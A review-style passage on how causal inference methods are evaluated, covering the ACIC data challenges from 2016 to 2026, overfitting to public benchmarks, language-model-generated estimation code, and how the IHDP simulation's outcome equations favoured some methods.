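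Zhao, Keele and Small were also concerned that the organisers' paper unfairly favoured automated methods, and two of them had already tried a different comparison. In *Comparing Covariate Prioritization via Matching to Machine Learning Methods for Causal Inference*, Keele and Small (2018) picked five real studies whose analysts had used expert knowledge to decide which variables mattered most when matching treated people to untreated ones. They named the five in a plan published in advance, then reanalysed each study with three black-box methods. This gave expert knowledge a role it could not have in the competition. But the benchmark in each study was the earlier matched estimate, not a known effect, so the comparison can show whether the two approaches disagree but not which is right.

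### Testing the whole study against an experiment

In *Comment: Causal Inference Competitions*, Karavani, El-Hay and colleagues (2019) argued that the steps before choosing an estimation method often matter more than the choice itself. In a real study, a researcher starts with a question, decides what trial would answer it, and finds the people, treatments and outcomes for that trial in a database. The researcher then works out which variables affect which others and chooses what to adjust for. The organisers of the 2016 competition did all of this for the entrants. Karavani and colleagues, who work at IBM, had entered that competition themselves.

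Karavani and colleagues also objected that the covariates had lost their meaning because the columns were unnamed. Entrants could either run software that tries to infer causal structure from data, which nobody did as far as they knew, or adjust for every covariate. The competition rewarded adjusting for everything because it was safe there, but a careful analyst would have to drop that habit in a real study, where it can introduce bias, as with head size, or make the estimate less precise.

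Several commentators wanted methods to be checked against real experiments. Zhao, Keele and Small likened simulated data to test-tube studies. They preferred comparing a method's estimate with the result of an experiment on the same question, which they considered the equivalent of testing in living organisms. Dorie and colleagues repeated their earlier reservations about such comparisons and added that those that guarantee ignorability tend to involve unusual settings, such as a highly specialised treatment given to university students with a short follow-up.

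Jensen (2019), in *Comment: Strengthening Empirical Evaluation of Causal Inference Methods*, was the most supportive of the five and mainly wanted more testing of more kinds. Dorie and colleagues report his view that such tests are especially useful for algorithms too complicated to assess by theory. He wanted competitions with several treatments or outcomes, at once or over time, and closer attention to whether the test data resemble real data. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, called the field's evaluation techniques "somewhat primitive".

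He also suggested using experimental data that contain every potential outcome. Experiments on people cannot produce such data, but a computer can run the same job under two settings, and a neural network can process the same input with and without an alteration. The organisers found the idea intriguing but noted that it would still give them only one real case, and they had wanted a range of realistic ones.

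Karavani and colleagues went furthest and proposed an *end-to-end* competition modeled on the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). In CASP, biologists announce proteins whose three-dimensional structures they are about to determine in the laboratory. Entrants receive each protein's amino acid sequence and submit a predicted structure, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory result without knowing who made them. Entrants cannot tune their methods to the answer because it has not yet been published.

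For causal inference, an organising body would collect medical or social trials that were about to report results. Suppose one trial compares two drugs for preventing strokes. Entrants would get temporary access to the trial's description and to ordinary health records of people who took either drug. They would decide which patients to include, consult experts, choose variables and estimate the difference in strokes. Assessors would then score the estimates blind against the trial's results. An entrant who adjusted for the wrong variable, or overlooked how patients came to be in the records, could now lose marks.

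A trial may yield only one average effect with its own uncertainty, a much cruder answer than the positions of many atoms in a protein structure. If the trial puts the reduction in strokes at 5 per thousand, give or take 3, assessors can't tell whether an estimate of 3 or 7 is better. Karavani and colleagues proposed scoring several outcomes and groups of patients, so that a competition would not depend on a single number.

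It can also be hard to tell why an estimate is wrong, since the error may come from the choice of patients, the choice of variables, the estimation method or the records themselves. *Using public clinical trial reports to probe non-experimental causal inference methods* reports this difficulty. It scores methods against published trials, which tests the method and the health records together, so a poor match can be hard to trace to either. Karavani and colleagues wanted entrants to submit each step as a separate module, so that assessors could combine one team's choice of variables with another team's estimator. The 2016 organisers had done something similar when they recombined parts of the leading entries.

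Dorie and colleagues called the proposal admirable and hoped somebody would take it on. They also asked people to keep their expectations of any one competition reasonable, since covering even a small area had taken them a huge amount of work. The proposers accepted that their plan could cover only a few trials at a time and would require far more of entrants.

They did not want it to replace simulation, which lets a tester vary one condition at a time. Simulation is better for showing why a method fails, while a trial is better for showing whether the whole study came close to the truth.

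### A library of methods instead of a winner

The Super Learner team drew a different lesson from the 2016 competition, where the organisers could barely use a dataset's properties to predict how large a method's error would be. In *Comment on "Automated Versus Do-It-Yourself Methods for Causal Inference"*, Gruber and van der Laan (2019) took this as support for their own approach, an ensemble that draws on a library of methods.

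Levy, Kennedy and colleagues used such a library in their entry to the following year's competition, described in *2017 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference Data Analysis Challenge*. They combined logistic regression, six versions of boosted trees, a random forest, neural networks, BART and several other models, after first screening the covariates by how strongly each one alone was associated with the outcome.

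Dorie and colleagues worried that this could become a "kitchen sink" approach, and still wanted to know why the original 2016 library had left out BART. They also noted that Gruber and van der Laan had made many decisions by hand before the automatic part began. These included adding squared and binary versions of the covariates, cutting down the resulting list, and trying to screen out variables that affected only the treatment. The organisers thought the success came from combining these decisions with the flexible method, and asked how many of the decisions a program could make.

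The failure to predict errors is weak support for using a library of methods. The methods kept nearly the same order from one setting to the next, so switching between them would have helped little. A library makes more sense as protection on a dataset unlike the competition's, where BART might do badly and another method in the library might not. It protects only against estimation error, though, because it weights its methods by how well they predict recorded outcomes. In the birth-weight example, every good predictor would lead to the same false effect of −5.

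### What failure under ideal conditions proves

The organisers' best reply was to the complaint from Hernán and others that the competition had tested methods only under ideal conditions. Several widely used methods had done poorly even under those conditions, in both the do-it-yourself and black-box tracks. If a method does not perform well under ideal circumstances, Dorie and colleagues wrote, statisticians "might want to think twice about recommending it to our students and colleagues".

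The argument depends on the unstated premise that the test is easier than reality in every respect that matters to the method. The competition was clearly easier in many respects, since ignorability held, nobody was missing from the data, and the variables had no measurement error.

In other respects the competition may have been harder than practice. The organisers kept few linear settings, so a linear regression that failed in 2016 could still do well in a field where outcomes are nearly linear. They also removed the covariates' names, and with them the information that expert-guided matching relies on. The do-it-yourself track does not resolve the problem of missing names, because its entrants could adapt their methods by hand but did not have the names either.

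So poor test results are the strongest evidence against a method when real data would expose the same weakness, as with default linear regression on 58 covariates with a curved outcome. They are much weaker evidence against a matching procedure that an expert would normally guide.

Even where the premise holds, the argument shows only that a method that fails the easy test will also fail the hard one. A method that passes the easy test could still fail the hard one, because only the hard test includes identification failure. BART's small errors in 2016 are a reason not to reject it, but they don't show whether a study failed to record a harmful event in the womb.

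A bad method can even give a more accurate answer by luck. In the birth-weight example, a method that always errs upwards by two points would give −3, which is closer to the true value of zero than the −5 from a method with no estimation error. But this doesn't justify using it, because a researcher who doesn't know about the hidden cause can't know which direction of error would help.

Dorie and colleagues, who organised the competition, mostly kept within these limits. They wanted the successful methods to "augment rather than supplant" good design. But when Zhao, Keele and Small doubted that the winners should be used in practice straight away, the organisers asked what evidence would be enough to recommend a method. More datasets from their own generator could not provide that evidence, because ignorability would hold in every one.

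## Later competitions and the reuse of their data

Later competitions at the same conference each used a new generator, so their results could show how the 2016 winners would do on data generated differently. Some also gave entrants problems that were not in the 2016 data.

### Treating the people with the worst prospects

Hahn, Dorie and Murray organised the next competition and describe it in *Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) Data Analysis Challenge 2017* (2019). They kept eight of the 58 covariates from 2016 and wrote 32 data-generating processes, each with 250 datasets, 8,000 in all. Ignorability again held throughout. The main theme, which they did not announce to entrants, was *targeted selection*, in which a person's chance of treatment depends on the outcome expected without it. This happens, for example, when a doctor saves a drug for the patients with the worst prognosis.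 Hahn and colleagues considered targeted selection highly plausible in real life but unlikely to arise from a generator like the 2016 one, which built its functions from random pieces.

Targeted selection is a problem for methods that *shrink* their estimates, or pull them towards zero to avoid fitting noise. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are severe cases and half are mild. Without treatment, severe cases end the year with a symptom score of 10 and mild cases with 0. The doctor gives a drug that has no effect to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

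A method that adjusts fully for severity finds no effect, which is correct. Now suppose that a method shrinks the estimated difference between severe and mild cases from 10 to 8. Two points of every severe case's score are left unexplained. Severe cases make up 80 per cent of the treated patients and 20 per cent of the untreated, so the method attributes part of the leftover to the drug:

$$2\times0.8-2\times0.2=1.2.$$

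The useless drug appears to raise the symptom score by 1.2 points. If the doctor had treated half of each group, the leftover would have averaged one point among both treated and untreated patients, and the same shrinkage would not have biased the estimated effect.

One remedy is to give the method an estimate of each person's propensity score as an extra input. This adds nothing when severity is a single yes-or-no variable, because the score then carries the same information as severity. But with many covariates, a method like BART may need many small splits to reconstruct a patient's prognosis, and it shrinks the contribution of each one. If doctors choose treatments based on prognosis, the propensity score summarizes much of that information in one number, which a few splits can capture.

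The results fit this account. Two versions of BART that took the propensity score as an input did particularly well, and so did *Bayesian causal forests* (BCF), a method based on BART. BCF uses one set of trees for the untreated outcome, with the propensity score as an input, and another for the treatment effect. Hahn and Murray are two of its inventors, and the organisers added it after the preliminary results were out, so its score mostly confirms that it works on the problem it was made for. The two BART entries are better evidence because they came from Carnegie and Hill, who had no part in building the 2017 data. The propensity score may still help less in practice, because an exact formula linked the chance of treatment to the untreated outcome in these data, and real doctors' judgements are noisier.

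No method reliably reached 95 per cent coverage. In 2016 every dataset had its own random functions, but in 2017 the 250 datasets from the same process differed only by chance. A 95 per cent interval is supposed to contain the true value in 95 per cent of such datasets.

The organisers also used the wrong formula to calculate the true effects for the eight processes in which the amount of noise varied between people. They dropped those results, and the faulty files remain online with a warning. The ground truth in a simulation is correct only if the code that computes it is correct, and an entrant whose estimates look wrong has no way to discover that the error is in the ground truth.

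### From 2018 to 2022

The 2018 competition drew too few entrants and method descriptions to support conclusions about what worked. Karavani and colleagues, who had competed in the two previous years, helped organise it. Researchers still use the 2018 data, although *DiffPO* (2024) notes that the effect is the same for everyone in most of the datasets. Such data can show whether a method reports differences between people that don't exist, but not whether it detects real ones. The 2019 competition used 32 data-generating processes in each of its tracks.

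The policy research firm Mathematica ran the 2022 competition with funding from the US agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Its staff designed the data to resemble those from evaluations of large health-care schemes (Mathematica, 2022). They produced 3,400 datasets, 200 from each of 17 data-generating processes. *On the Gaussian process limit of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2024) reuses some of these datasets and describes them as containing four years of spending records for about 300,000 patients in 500 medical practices. Some practices joined a scheme after the second year, and entrants had to estimate its effect on spending.

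Records from before the scheme allow a different comparison, called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose average spending rises from $1,000 to $1,080 in the practices that joined and from $900 to $1,000 in the others. Spending rose by $80 among the joiners and $100 among the others, so the estimated effect is a saving of $20, even though the joiners spent more in both periods. The method assumes that, without the scheme, spending would have risen by the same amount in joining and non-joining practices with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups need not have started at the same level.

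Dan Thal and Mariel Finucane published the results in 2023 as *Causal Methods Madness*. According to *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025), they found that tree-based methods performed best and that intervals derived from a statistical model were generally better than those from the *bootstrap*, which refits a method to many resampled copies of the data. Wang, Zhao and Chen report in *InferenceEvolve* (2026) that, across 58 entries, the median RMSE was 23.2 and the median coverage of intervals meant to contain the truth 90 per cent of the time was 57 per cent.

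BCF did not repeat its earlier success. Kokandakar, Kang and Deshpande (2023), in *Bayesian Causal Forests & the 2022 ACIC Data Challenge*, call their BCF results "fairly middling". Their entry had an average RMSE of 20.5 and coverage of 52 per cent when fitted to individual patients, and a slightly worse RMSE of 23.0 but much better coverage of 84 per cent when fitted to averages for each practice. Their implementation may partly explain these results. The existing software needed more memory than their computers had, so they wrote their own, and they estimated the propensity score with a model that could represent only simple relationships. When they reanalysed the data with a more flexible propensity model, the intervals were often better calibrated and the errors tended to be a little smaller.

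Wei, Epland and Liu describe a much simpler entry in *Inverse Probability Weighting Difference-in-Differences (IPWDID)*. It was an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate that reweighted practices by their estimated chance of joining the scheme. They made strong simplifying assumptions and meant it as a benchmark, but it ranked in the top half. In 2016 the simple methods had come last. A likely reason for the change is that doing well in 2022 depended on using the earlier years sensibly, which a simple method can do, while doing well in 2016 depended on fitting curves and steps.

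### Five arms and no overall winner

The competition returned in 2026 after a gap of several years, with a different question. ACIC (2026) describes 9,000 fairly small datasets in which each person is randomly assigned to one of five arms, a control and four treatments. Entrants must estimate each treatment's effect on individuals, on two subgroups, on the sample and on the wider population, and identify the best treatment at each level. Entrants with limited computing power can analyse a selection of 18 datasets. The organisers welcomed generative AI if entrants described how they used it and supplied code that others could rerun. Entries closed in April, with results to follow at the conference in May.

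Even with random assignment, choosing the largest of several estimated treatment effects introduces bias. Suppose four treatments each have a true effect of 2, the five groups (four treatments and a control) are equally large, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The largest of the four estimates will average about 2.7, because the highest estimate tends to be one that chance has inflated. A method that shrinks its estimates can reduce this error, although shrinkage created a bias in the 2017 example.

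The organisers decided not to produce a single ranking because different methods suit different tasks. In 2017, Hahn and colleagues had also thought it unhelpful to name a winner, and they preferred the word "challenge" to "contest".

Methods built from trees did well in 2016, 2017 and 2022, but the three results are not equally independent. The 2017 data reused covariates from 2016, and Dorie helped to organise both competitions. Ten of the 22 methods listed for 2017 were also versions of BART, which gave BART a good chance of appearing near the top. The 2022 result is stronger evidence because a different organisation built the data, to imitate a different kind of study. It supports trees as a family but is less useful for choosing one program, since BCF fell from the leading group to the middle of the field.

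### Scoring new methods on the 2016 data

Researchers still test new methods on the 2016 datasets, but rarely on the same ones. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) uses the first ten datasets from each of the 77 settings. *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021) uses all 77 settings but drops three covariates that its methods could not handle well. Wang and colleagues used a release with only five data-generating processes. Scores on "ACIC 2016" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

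The organisers of the 2016 competition asked for the average effect on the treated, while many later papers use its data to score estimates for individuals. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* argues that these data favour T-learners and S-learners, because the effect is the difference between two simulated outcome functions. A *T-learner* fits one model to the treated people and another to the untreated, then subtracts one prediction from the other. An *S-learner* fits a single model with the treatment as an input, as BART does. A method designed for an effect with a simple pattern of its own is less suited to such data. The 2017 generator specified the effect separately, with a short formula in four covariates, which suits a method like BCF.

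A benchmark also can't reveal the influence of a property that hardly varies within it. Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues ran into this problem in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (October 2026). Their version of BCF is meant for treatments that affect only a few kinds of people. In one of their own simulations, the treatment worked only in two regions of the data, and their method reported an effect for 17 per cent of the people who had none, compared with 33 per cent for ordinary BCF.

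Before fitting anything to the 2016 data, Aguilar and colleagues measured the share of people whose treatment effect differed from the average by more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome. They sorted the 77 settings by this share and drew 20 from across the range. One had a constant effect, so its share was zero. In the other 19, the share was between 89 and 98 per cent. The 2016 organisers had varied how many terms the effect depended on, but almost any such term changes the effect for nearly everyone.

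On those 19 settings, the new method's error was 0.99 times that of BCF. It did better in ten and worse in nine. Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not show how the comparison depends on the share of people affected. The data contain no setting of the kind the new method was built for, so the 0.99 alone does not show that the method is pointless. A second version, which also concentrates its trees on a few covariates, had 0.88 times BCF's error and did better in 18 of the 19 settings.

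### How a public generator produces overfitting

*Overfitting* usually means that a model has learned the noise in its training data. A research field can overfit a benchmark in much the same way, by trying many methods on it and keeping those that score well. Suppose version $m$ of a method, tested on generator $g$, beats the average version by

$$S_{mg}=a_m+b_{mg}+e_{mg}.$$

Here $a_m$ is an advantage that would appear on any generator, $b_{mg}$ is an advantage specific to this generator, and $e_{mg}$ is luck with the particular datasets. With thousands of datasets, $e_{mg}$ nearly disappears, but $b_{mg}$ remains.

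Suppose the general advantages of 100 versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their advantages specific to the old generator independently follow one with a standard deviation of 4. Their total scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and the best of the 100 will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above the mean. Only $9/25$ of that lead is general, so it would shrink to about 4.5 points on a new generator but stay at 12.5 on fresh datasets from the old one.

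Trying more versions makes the exaggeration worse. With 1,000 versions, the expected lead rises to about 16 points, of which fewer than 6 would remain if the generator changed. The same search can happen without anyone cheating if twenty teams each try fifty versions and publish their best.

Aguilar and colleagues drew their settings at random before fitting any model, so they could not pick settings that favored their method. This could not remove the influence of the previous ten years, in which other researchers had used the same benchmark to decide which ideas were worth pursuing.

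### Language models with and without the answer key

A language model can write and test a hundred versions without the labour that used to limit such a search. Two papers from 2026 show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the model receives scores as it works.

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, published in June 2026, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues sent the 2016 competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2, collected 20 separate scripts and ran them on all 7,700 datasets. Three scripts crashed. Five produced absurd estimates, with RMSEs from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. Eight used *causal forests*, a tree-based method with a ready-made package, and their errors were comparable with those of the middling human entries, though their intervals were worse. Most of the others tried to implement a weighting method from scratch and contained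 mistakes. None used BART, although the published account of the competition lists it among the winners.

Perrett and colleagues conclude that the model was less accurate and far less consistent than human experts. The inconsistency is clear, but the comparison somewhat favours the humans. The expert group includes nine methods that the organisers built after seeing the 2016 scores, and it leaves out six simple or older entries, which the paper labels "historical strawmen". Two of the paper's four authors, Hill and Scott, were among those organisers. A human entrant would also normally run a script before submitting it, which should catch a crash. The test also covers only one model, which is no longer OpenAI's latest.

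In April, Wang and colleagues described InferenceEvolve, a system that lets language models learn from the scores of the programs they write. It starts with a simple program that estimates effects. A language model, usually GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reads some earlier programs with their scores and writes a new one. The system runs the new program on training datasets, stores it if it works, and repeats the cycle up to 100 times. It then scores the best program once on held-out datasets. For the 2016 data, it trained on 20 datasets and held out 80.

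In one set of runs the training score came from the true effects. In another it came from a *proxy*, a score calculated only from data that a researcher would have. For the 2016 data it starts by estimating each person's effect as

$$\tilde\tau=\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0+\frac{Z(Y-\hat\mu_1)}{\hat e}-\frac{(1-Z)(Y-\hat\mu_0)}{1-\hat e},$$

where $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the person's predicted outcomes with and without treatment and $\hat e$ is the estimated propensity score. Take a pupil with predicted marks of 60 with tutoring and 50 without, who had an even chance of being tutored, was tutored, and got 64. The proxy effect is $10+4/0.5=18$. Such values are very noisy for one person but average out correctly over many similar people if either the outcome predictions or the propensity scores are right. The system rewards programs whose estimates come close to them, along with two related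 checks.

| Data and error measure | Best standard method | Tuned on true effects: best run (mean) | Tuned on the proxy: best run (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, individual effects (PEHE) | 1.28 | 0.86 (1.01) | 1.50 (2.04) |
| 2016, average effect | 0.147 | 0.087 (0.114) | 0.156 (0.170) |
| 2022, average effect on the treated (RMSE) | 23.4 | 14.4 (22.6) | 16.9 (19.7) |

On the 2016 data, every run tuned on the true effects beat the best standard method, and no run tuned on the proxy did. The proxy's scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with the true scores, possibly because the proxy estimates propensity scores with a logistic regression, while many of the 2016 treatment functions have curves or steps. On the 2022 data, with a proxy adapted to difference-in-differences, the runs tuned on the proxy did better on average than those tuned on the true effects, although the best proxy run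 did not beat the best run tuned on the true effects. A researcher with real data would have only the proxy and could not tell from it which case applied.

The gains from feedback on known answers are also hard to interpret. On the 2022 data, the median evolved program had an RMSE of 18.8 and coverage of 84 per cent, clearly better than the median human entry. But the programs had up to 100 rounds of feedback on 30 datasets with known true effects, while the human entrants had to submit without seeing the true effects. The standard methods used for the 2016 comparison were not tuned this way either, and the 2016 organisers had wanted to avoid this kind of imbalance.

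Every held-back dataset came from the same benchmark as the training data, so testing on them guards against luck with particular datasets, the $e_{mg}$ above, but not against $b_{mg}$. Wang and colleagues present the programs' tailoring to each benchmark as a strength. Some of this tailoring is sensible. Nearly all the programs for the 2022 data used regressions suited to repeated yearly records, even though the instructions wrongly described treatment as randomised. Treatment was confounded in 16 of the competition's 17 processes.

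The programs also diverged on the three benchmarks without repeated records, which is harder to explain. Most of those tuned on the 2016 data were *X-learners*, which estimate individual effects by comparing each person's outcome with a prediction from the other group. Most of those tuned on a job-training benchmark instead used corrections based on the propensity score. Either the two problems require different methods, or each search had adapted to its own generator. Since the programs take the same kind of input and return the same kind of output, Wang and colleagues could find out by running each one, with only the column names changed, on the benchmarks it was not tuned on.

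## How the IHDP benchmark favoured some methods

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tested methods for estimating individual effects on a simulated benchmark that predates the 2016 competition. It is based on the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised experiment that offered specialist child care to premature babies with low birth weight. Jennifer Hill built the benchmark for her 2011 paper on BART, as one of several data-generating processes for comparing estimates of the average effect on the treated. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to score estimates for individuals, and by 2021 almost every paper on such methods at the field's main conferences used it, according to *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021). Researchers still use it. For example, *B-SLIM* (2026) tests a new relative of BART on it.

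Curth and colleagues examined why some methods did so much better than others on IHDP. Much of the difference came from the two equations that produce the outcomes.

### One curve and one straight line

Hill removed the treated children of nonwhite mothers to create the kind of imbalance found in non-randomised studies. That left 747 children, 139 treated and 608 untreated, with 25 covariates describing the children and their mothers. The untreated children of nonwhite mothers no longer had treated counterparts, so overlap failed for them, as it did for Dev in the tutoring example.

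The children and their covariates are real, but the outcomes are simulated. For a child with covariates $x$, the expected outcomes without and with treatment are

$$\mu_0(x)=\exp\big((x+A)\beta\big),\qquad \mu_1(x)=x\beta-\omega.$$

Here $\beta$ is a list of weights, one for each covariate. The generator redraws each weight in every run, setting it to 0 with probability 0.6, and to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with probability 0.1 each. $A$ shifts the covariates by fixed amounts. The generator then sets $\omega$ so that the average effect among the treated children is exactly 4. The children and their treatments are the same in every run.

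If we leave out $A$ and write $s$ for the weighted sum $x\beta$, the untreated outcome is $e^s$, the treated outcome is $s-\omega$, and the effect is $s-\omega-e^s$. For example, if equal numbers of treated children have $s$ equal to −1, 0 and 1, an average effect of 4 requires $\omega\approx-5.36$.

| $s$ | Untreated outcome | Treated outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 4.36 | 3.99 |
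| 0 | 1.00 | 5.36 | 4.36 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.36 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.36 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 8.36 | −11.72 |
| 4 | 54.60 | 9.36 | −45.24 |

The treatment raises every treated child's outcome by about 4 points, but it would lower the outcome of an untreated child with $s=4$ by about 45 points. Fixing the average effect among the treated does not prevent this. In the 100 versions of the data that Poinsot and colleagues list, the average effect over all children ranges from −0.6 to 12.6.

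How much the effect varies depends on the weights. When few covariates have a weight, $s$ stays near zero for everyone, and near zero $e^s$ is roughly $1+s$. The effect is then about

$$s-\omega-(1+s)=-\omega-1,$$

which is the same for every child. When many covariates have a weight, some children reach the steep part of the exponential. Curth and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the true effects among the test children in each of 100 runs, and it ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. In the runs with the largest spread, the treatment does some children enormous harm. This is hard to square with the original experiment, which found that the care improved cognitive test scores. As far as Curth and colleagues know, nobody designed these outcomes to resemble a real situation.

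### How ten runs can decide an average of 100

The result that puzzled Curth and colleagues came from *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016), by Shalit, Johansson and Sontag. Shalit also helped organise the 2016 competition. The paper introduced TARNet, a neural network whose first layers process every child's covariates and feed two branches, or *heads*. One head predicts the outcome with treatment and the other predicts it without. Each child's record trains only one head, the one that matches whether the child was treated. The estimated effect is the difference between the two predictions.

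Over 1,000 runs, TARNet's average error on individual effects (PEHE) was 0.88, compared with 3.8 for causal forests. On children held back from training, the errors were 0.95 and 3.8. A *causal forest* groups children with similar effects and compares the treated with the untreated inside each group. Applied researchers in economics already used the method, and it has theoretical guarantees, so such a large gap needed explaining.

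Part of the explanation is the averaging. Here are two invented methods, each scored on 100 runs.

| | Error in 90 ordinary runs | Error in 10 extreme runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 35 | 3.77 |

B has the lower error in nine runs out of ten, but its average error is about four times A's because the ten extreme runs contribute 350 of the 377 points in its total. One remedy is to divide each error by the spread of the true effects in that run. If the spread is 1 in the ordinary runs and 50 in the extreme ones, A's average becomes 0.46 and B's becomes 0.34, so B ranks ahead of A.

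The real scores are skewed in the same way. Curth and colleagues found a long tail of runs with very large errors, which also had the largest spread in true effects. Among the runs with a small spread, the forests they tested did better than the neural networks. They recommend scaling the errors or comparing methods run by run. The published averages gave most of the weight to the extreme runs, which are the least realistic in the benchmark. A user might have a reason to care most about those runs, but nobody argued for weighting them this way.

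### Subtracting two curves or fitting the difference

TARNet is a neural network that estimates two outcomes and subtracts one from the other, while a causal forest is built from trees and estimates the difference directly. To separate the effects of these two differences, Curth and colleagues tested forests and networks with both strategies on the 100 runs. On the original data, subtracting did better than estimating directly, and over all the runs the networks did better than the forests.

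Forests predict poorly at the steep end of the exponential. A forest predicts a child's outcome by averaging the outcomes of similar children, and a child at the edge of the data has similar children on only one side. In the table above, the untreated outcome at $s=3$ is 20.1. If most of the similar children have a lower $s$, a forest might predict 14. If it correctly estimated the treated outcome at 8.4, it would estimate the effect as −5.6 instead of −11.7. In the runs with a wide spread, plots of predicted against true effects showed large errors of this kind for a small group of children.

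The choice between subtracting and estimating directly depends on which function is easiest to learn. Subtracting two estimated curves gives an error that obeys

$$E\big[(\hat\tau-\tau)^2\big]\le 2\,E\big[(\hat\mu_1-\mu_1)^2\big]+2\,E\big[(\hat\mu_0-\mu_0)^2\big],$$

where $\tau=\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the effect. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the estimate of the harder curve. Direct methods try to get rid of whatever the two curves share. One of them, the *R-learner*, starts from the average outcome $m(x)$ of all children with covariates $x$, treated and untreated together. If $e(x)$ is the propensity score, then $m(x)=\mu_0(x)+e(x)\tau(x)$. A child's own outcome is $Y=\mu_0(x)+Z\tau(x)$ plus noise. Subtracting one from the other gives

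$$Y-m(x)=\big(Z-e(x)\big)\,\tau(x)+\text{noise}.$$

The untreated curve $\mu_0$ no longer appears. The method first estimates $m$ and $e$, then looks for the $\tau$ that best fits the residuals.

This is worthwhile when $\tau$ is simpler than the two curves. In IHDP it isn't, because one curve is exponential and the other is straight, so their difference is exponential too. A direct method has to learn a function as difficult as the exponential curve, and Curth and colleagues suspect that errors from its first step also carry over into the second. *ActiveCQ* (2025), which uses IHDP as a realistic test case, also says that the curves' different shapes make their difference particularly hard to estimate.

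Curth and colleagues then made one change. They added the untreated curve to the treated one:

$$\mu_1^*(x)=\mu_1(x)+\mu_0(x),\qquad \mu_1^*(x)-\mu_0(x)=x\beta-\omega.$$

Both outcomes now contain the exponential, and the effect is linear. In the worked example at $s=3$, the treated outcome becomes 28.4 and the effect 8.4. If a forest underestimates both outcomes by 6 points, the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect is still 8.4.

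The ranking changed almost completely, although the children, their covariates and their treatments were the same as before. Causal forests did best throughout, direct methods improved relative to the others, and the networks lost their clear advantage. A paper introducing causal forests on this version could have reported that they beat TARNet as confidently as TARNet's paper reported the opposite.

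Neither version is the correct one, though Curth and colleagues note that simulations elsewhere usually add a separate effect to a shared baseline, as the altered version does. Doctors often similarly distinguish characteristics that predict how a patient will do under any treatment from those that predict how much the treatment will help. IHDP lacks this distinction because any covariate with a weight affects both the untreated outcome and the effect. A method built to separate the two kinds of covariate therefore has no advantage on IHDP and will probably score badly. Because reviewers expect good IHDP results, this could discourage people from developing such methods.

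TARNet also had an advantage over two completely separate networks, because the same weighted sum $x\beta$ determines both outcomes in IHDP and TARNet's shared layers can learn it once. Sharing layers may well help on real data, where the same characteristics often matter with and without treatment, but the two outcomes are unlikely to be as exactly related as they are in IHDP.

### Why the 2016 competition showed few reversals

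These results seem to conflict with the 2016 competition, where only 4 per cent of the variation in log error came from particular methods doing better or worse in particular settings. If one change to an outcome function can reverse a ranking, we might expect the competition's 77 settings to have produced many reversals.

The competition scored the average effect on the treated, and errors on individuals can cancel in an average. In the results of Shalit and colleagues, two separate linear regressions, one for treated children and one for untreated, had an individual-level error of 2.4, compared with 0.88 for TARNet. But the regressions had the smaller error on the average effect over the same children, 0.14 compared with 0.26. A change in the outcome function that changes how methods rank on individual effects may therefore leave their ranking on the average effect unchanged.

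The 2016 analysis also used the logarithm of the error, so a few extreme datasets could not dominate it. Because the gaps between strong and weak entries were large, reversals among the strong entries could make up only a small part of the total.

The range of settings also mattered. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, took three of the 2016 settings that differed only in how much the effect varied between people, and scored the methods' estimates of individual effects on ten datasets from each. The direct methods clearly did best when the effect was constant. All the methods were close when it varied a little, and the methods that subtract generally did best when it varied a lot. The 2016 data therefore contain the reversal, but only 2 of the 77 settings have a constant effect, while 32 have low variation and 43 have high variation, so the settings that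 favour direct methods have little influence on an overall analysis.

Forests beat networks in this test, the opposite of the IHDP result, even though the three settings have exponential outcome functions and plenty of data. Curth and van der Schaar found a likely reason in the competition's code, which converts 27 count variables, such as a number of cigarettes, into binary ones before computing the outcomes. A tree splits people at thresholds, so it can easily recover such a rule, while a network has to approximate a sudden jump. When Curth and van der Schaar gave both methods the converted variables, the networks improved substantially and the forests' errors did not change.

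An analysis of how methods respond to different settings could not have detected this, because the conversion is part of the generator and applies in every setting. A method that benefits from the conversion in every setting looks like a better method, and its advantage is part of the 37 per cent of variation due to average differences between methods. The conversion may account for some of the success of tree-based methods in 2016, but Curth and van der Schaar did not test BART, so we can't tell how much from their results.

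### Tuning with and without the answer key

Most of these methods also have *hyperparameters*, settings that the user chooses before fitting, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Curth and colleagues ran every method with standard settings, and the networks' settings were similar to those Shalit and colleagues had used for IHDP. So some of the networks' advantage on the original data could come from settings that suited those data.

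In *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023) ran common methods with many hyperparameter settings on IHDP and three other benchmarks. They found that hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method. In one comparison, they picked the best settings using the true effects in the test data, which they call the *oracle*. Most of the methods then matched or beat the best published results, regardless of their strategy or the kind of model they were built from.

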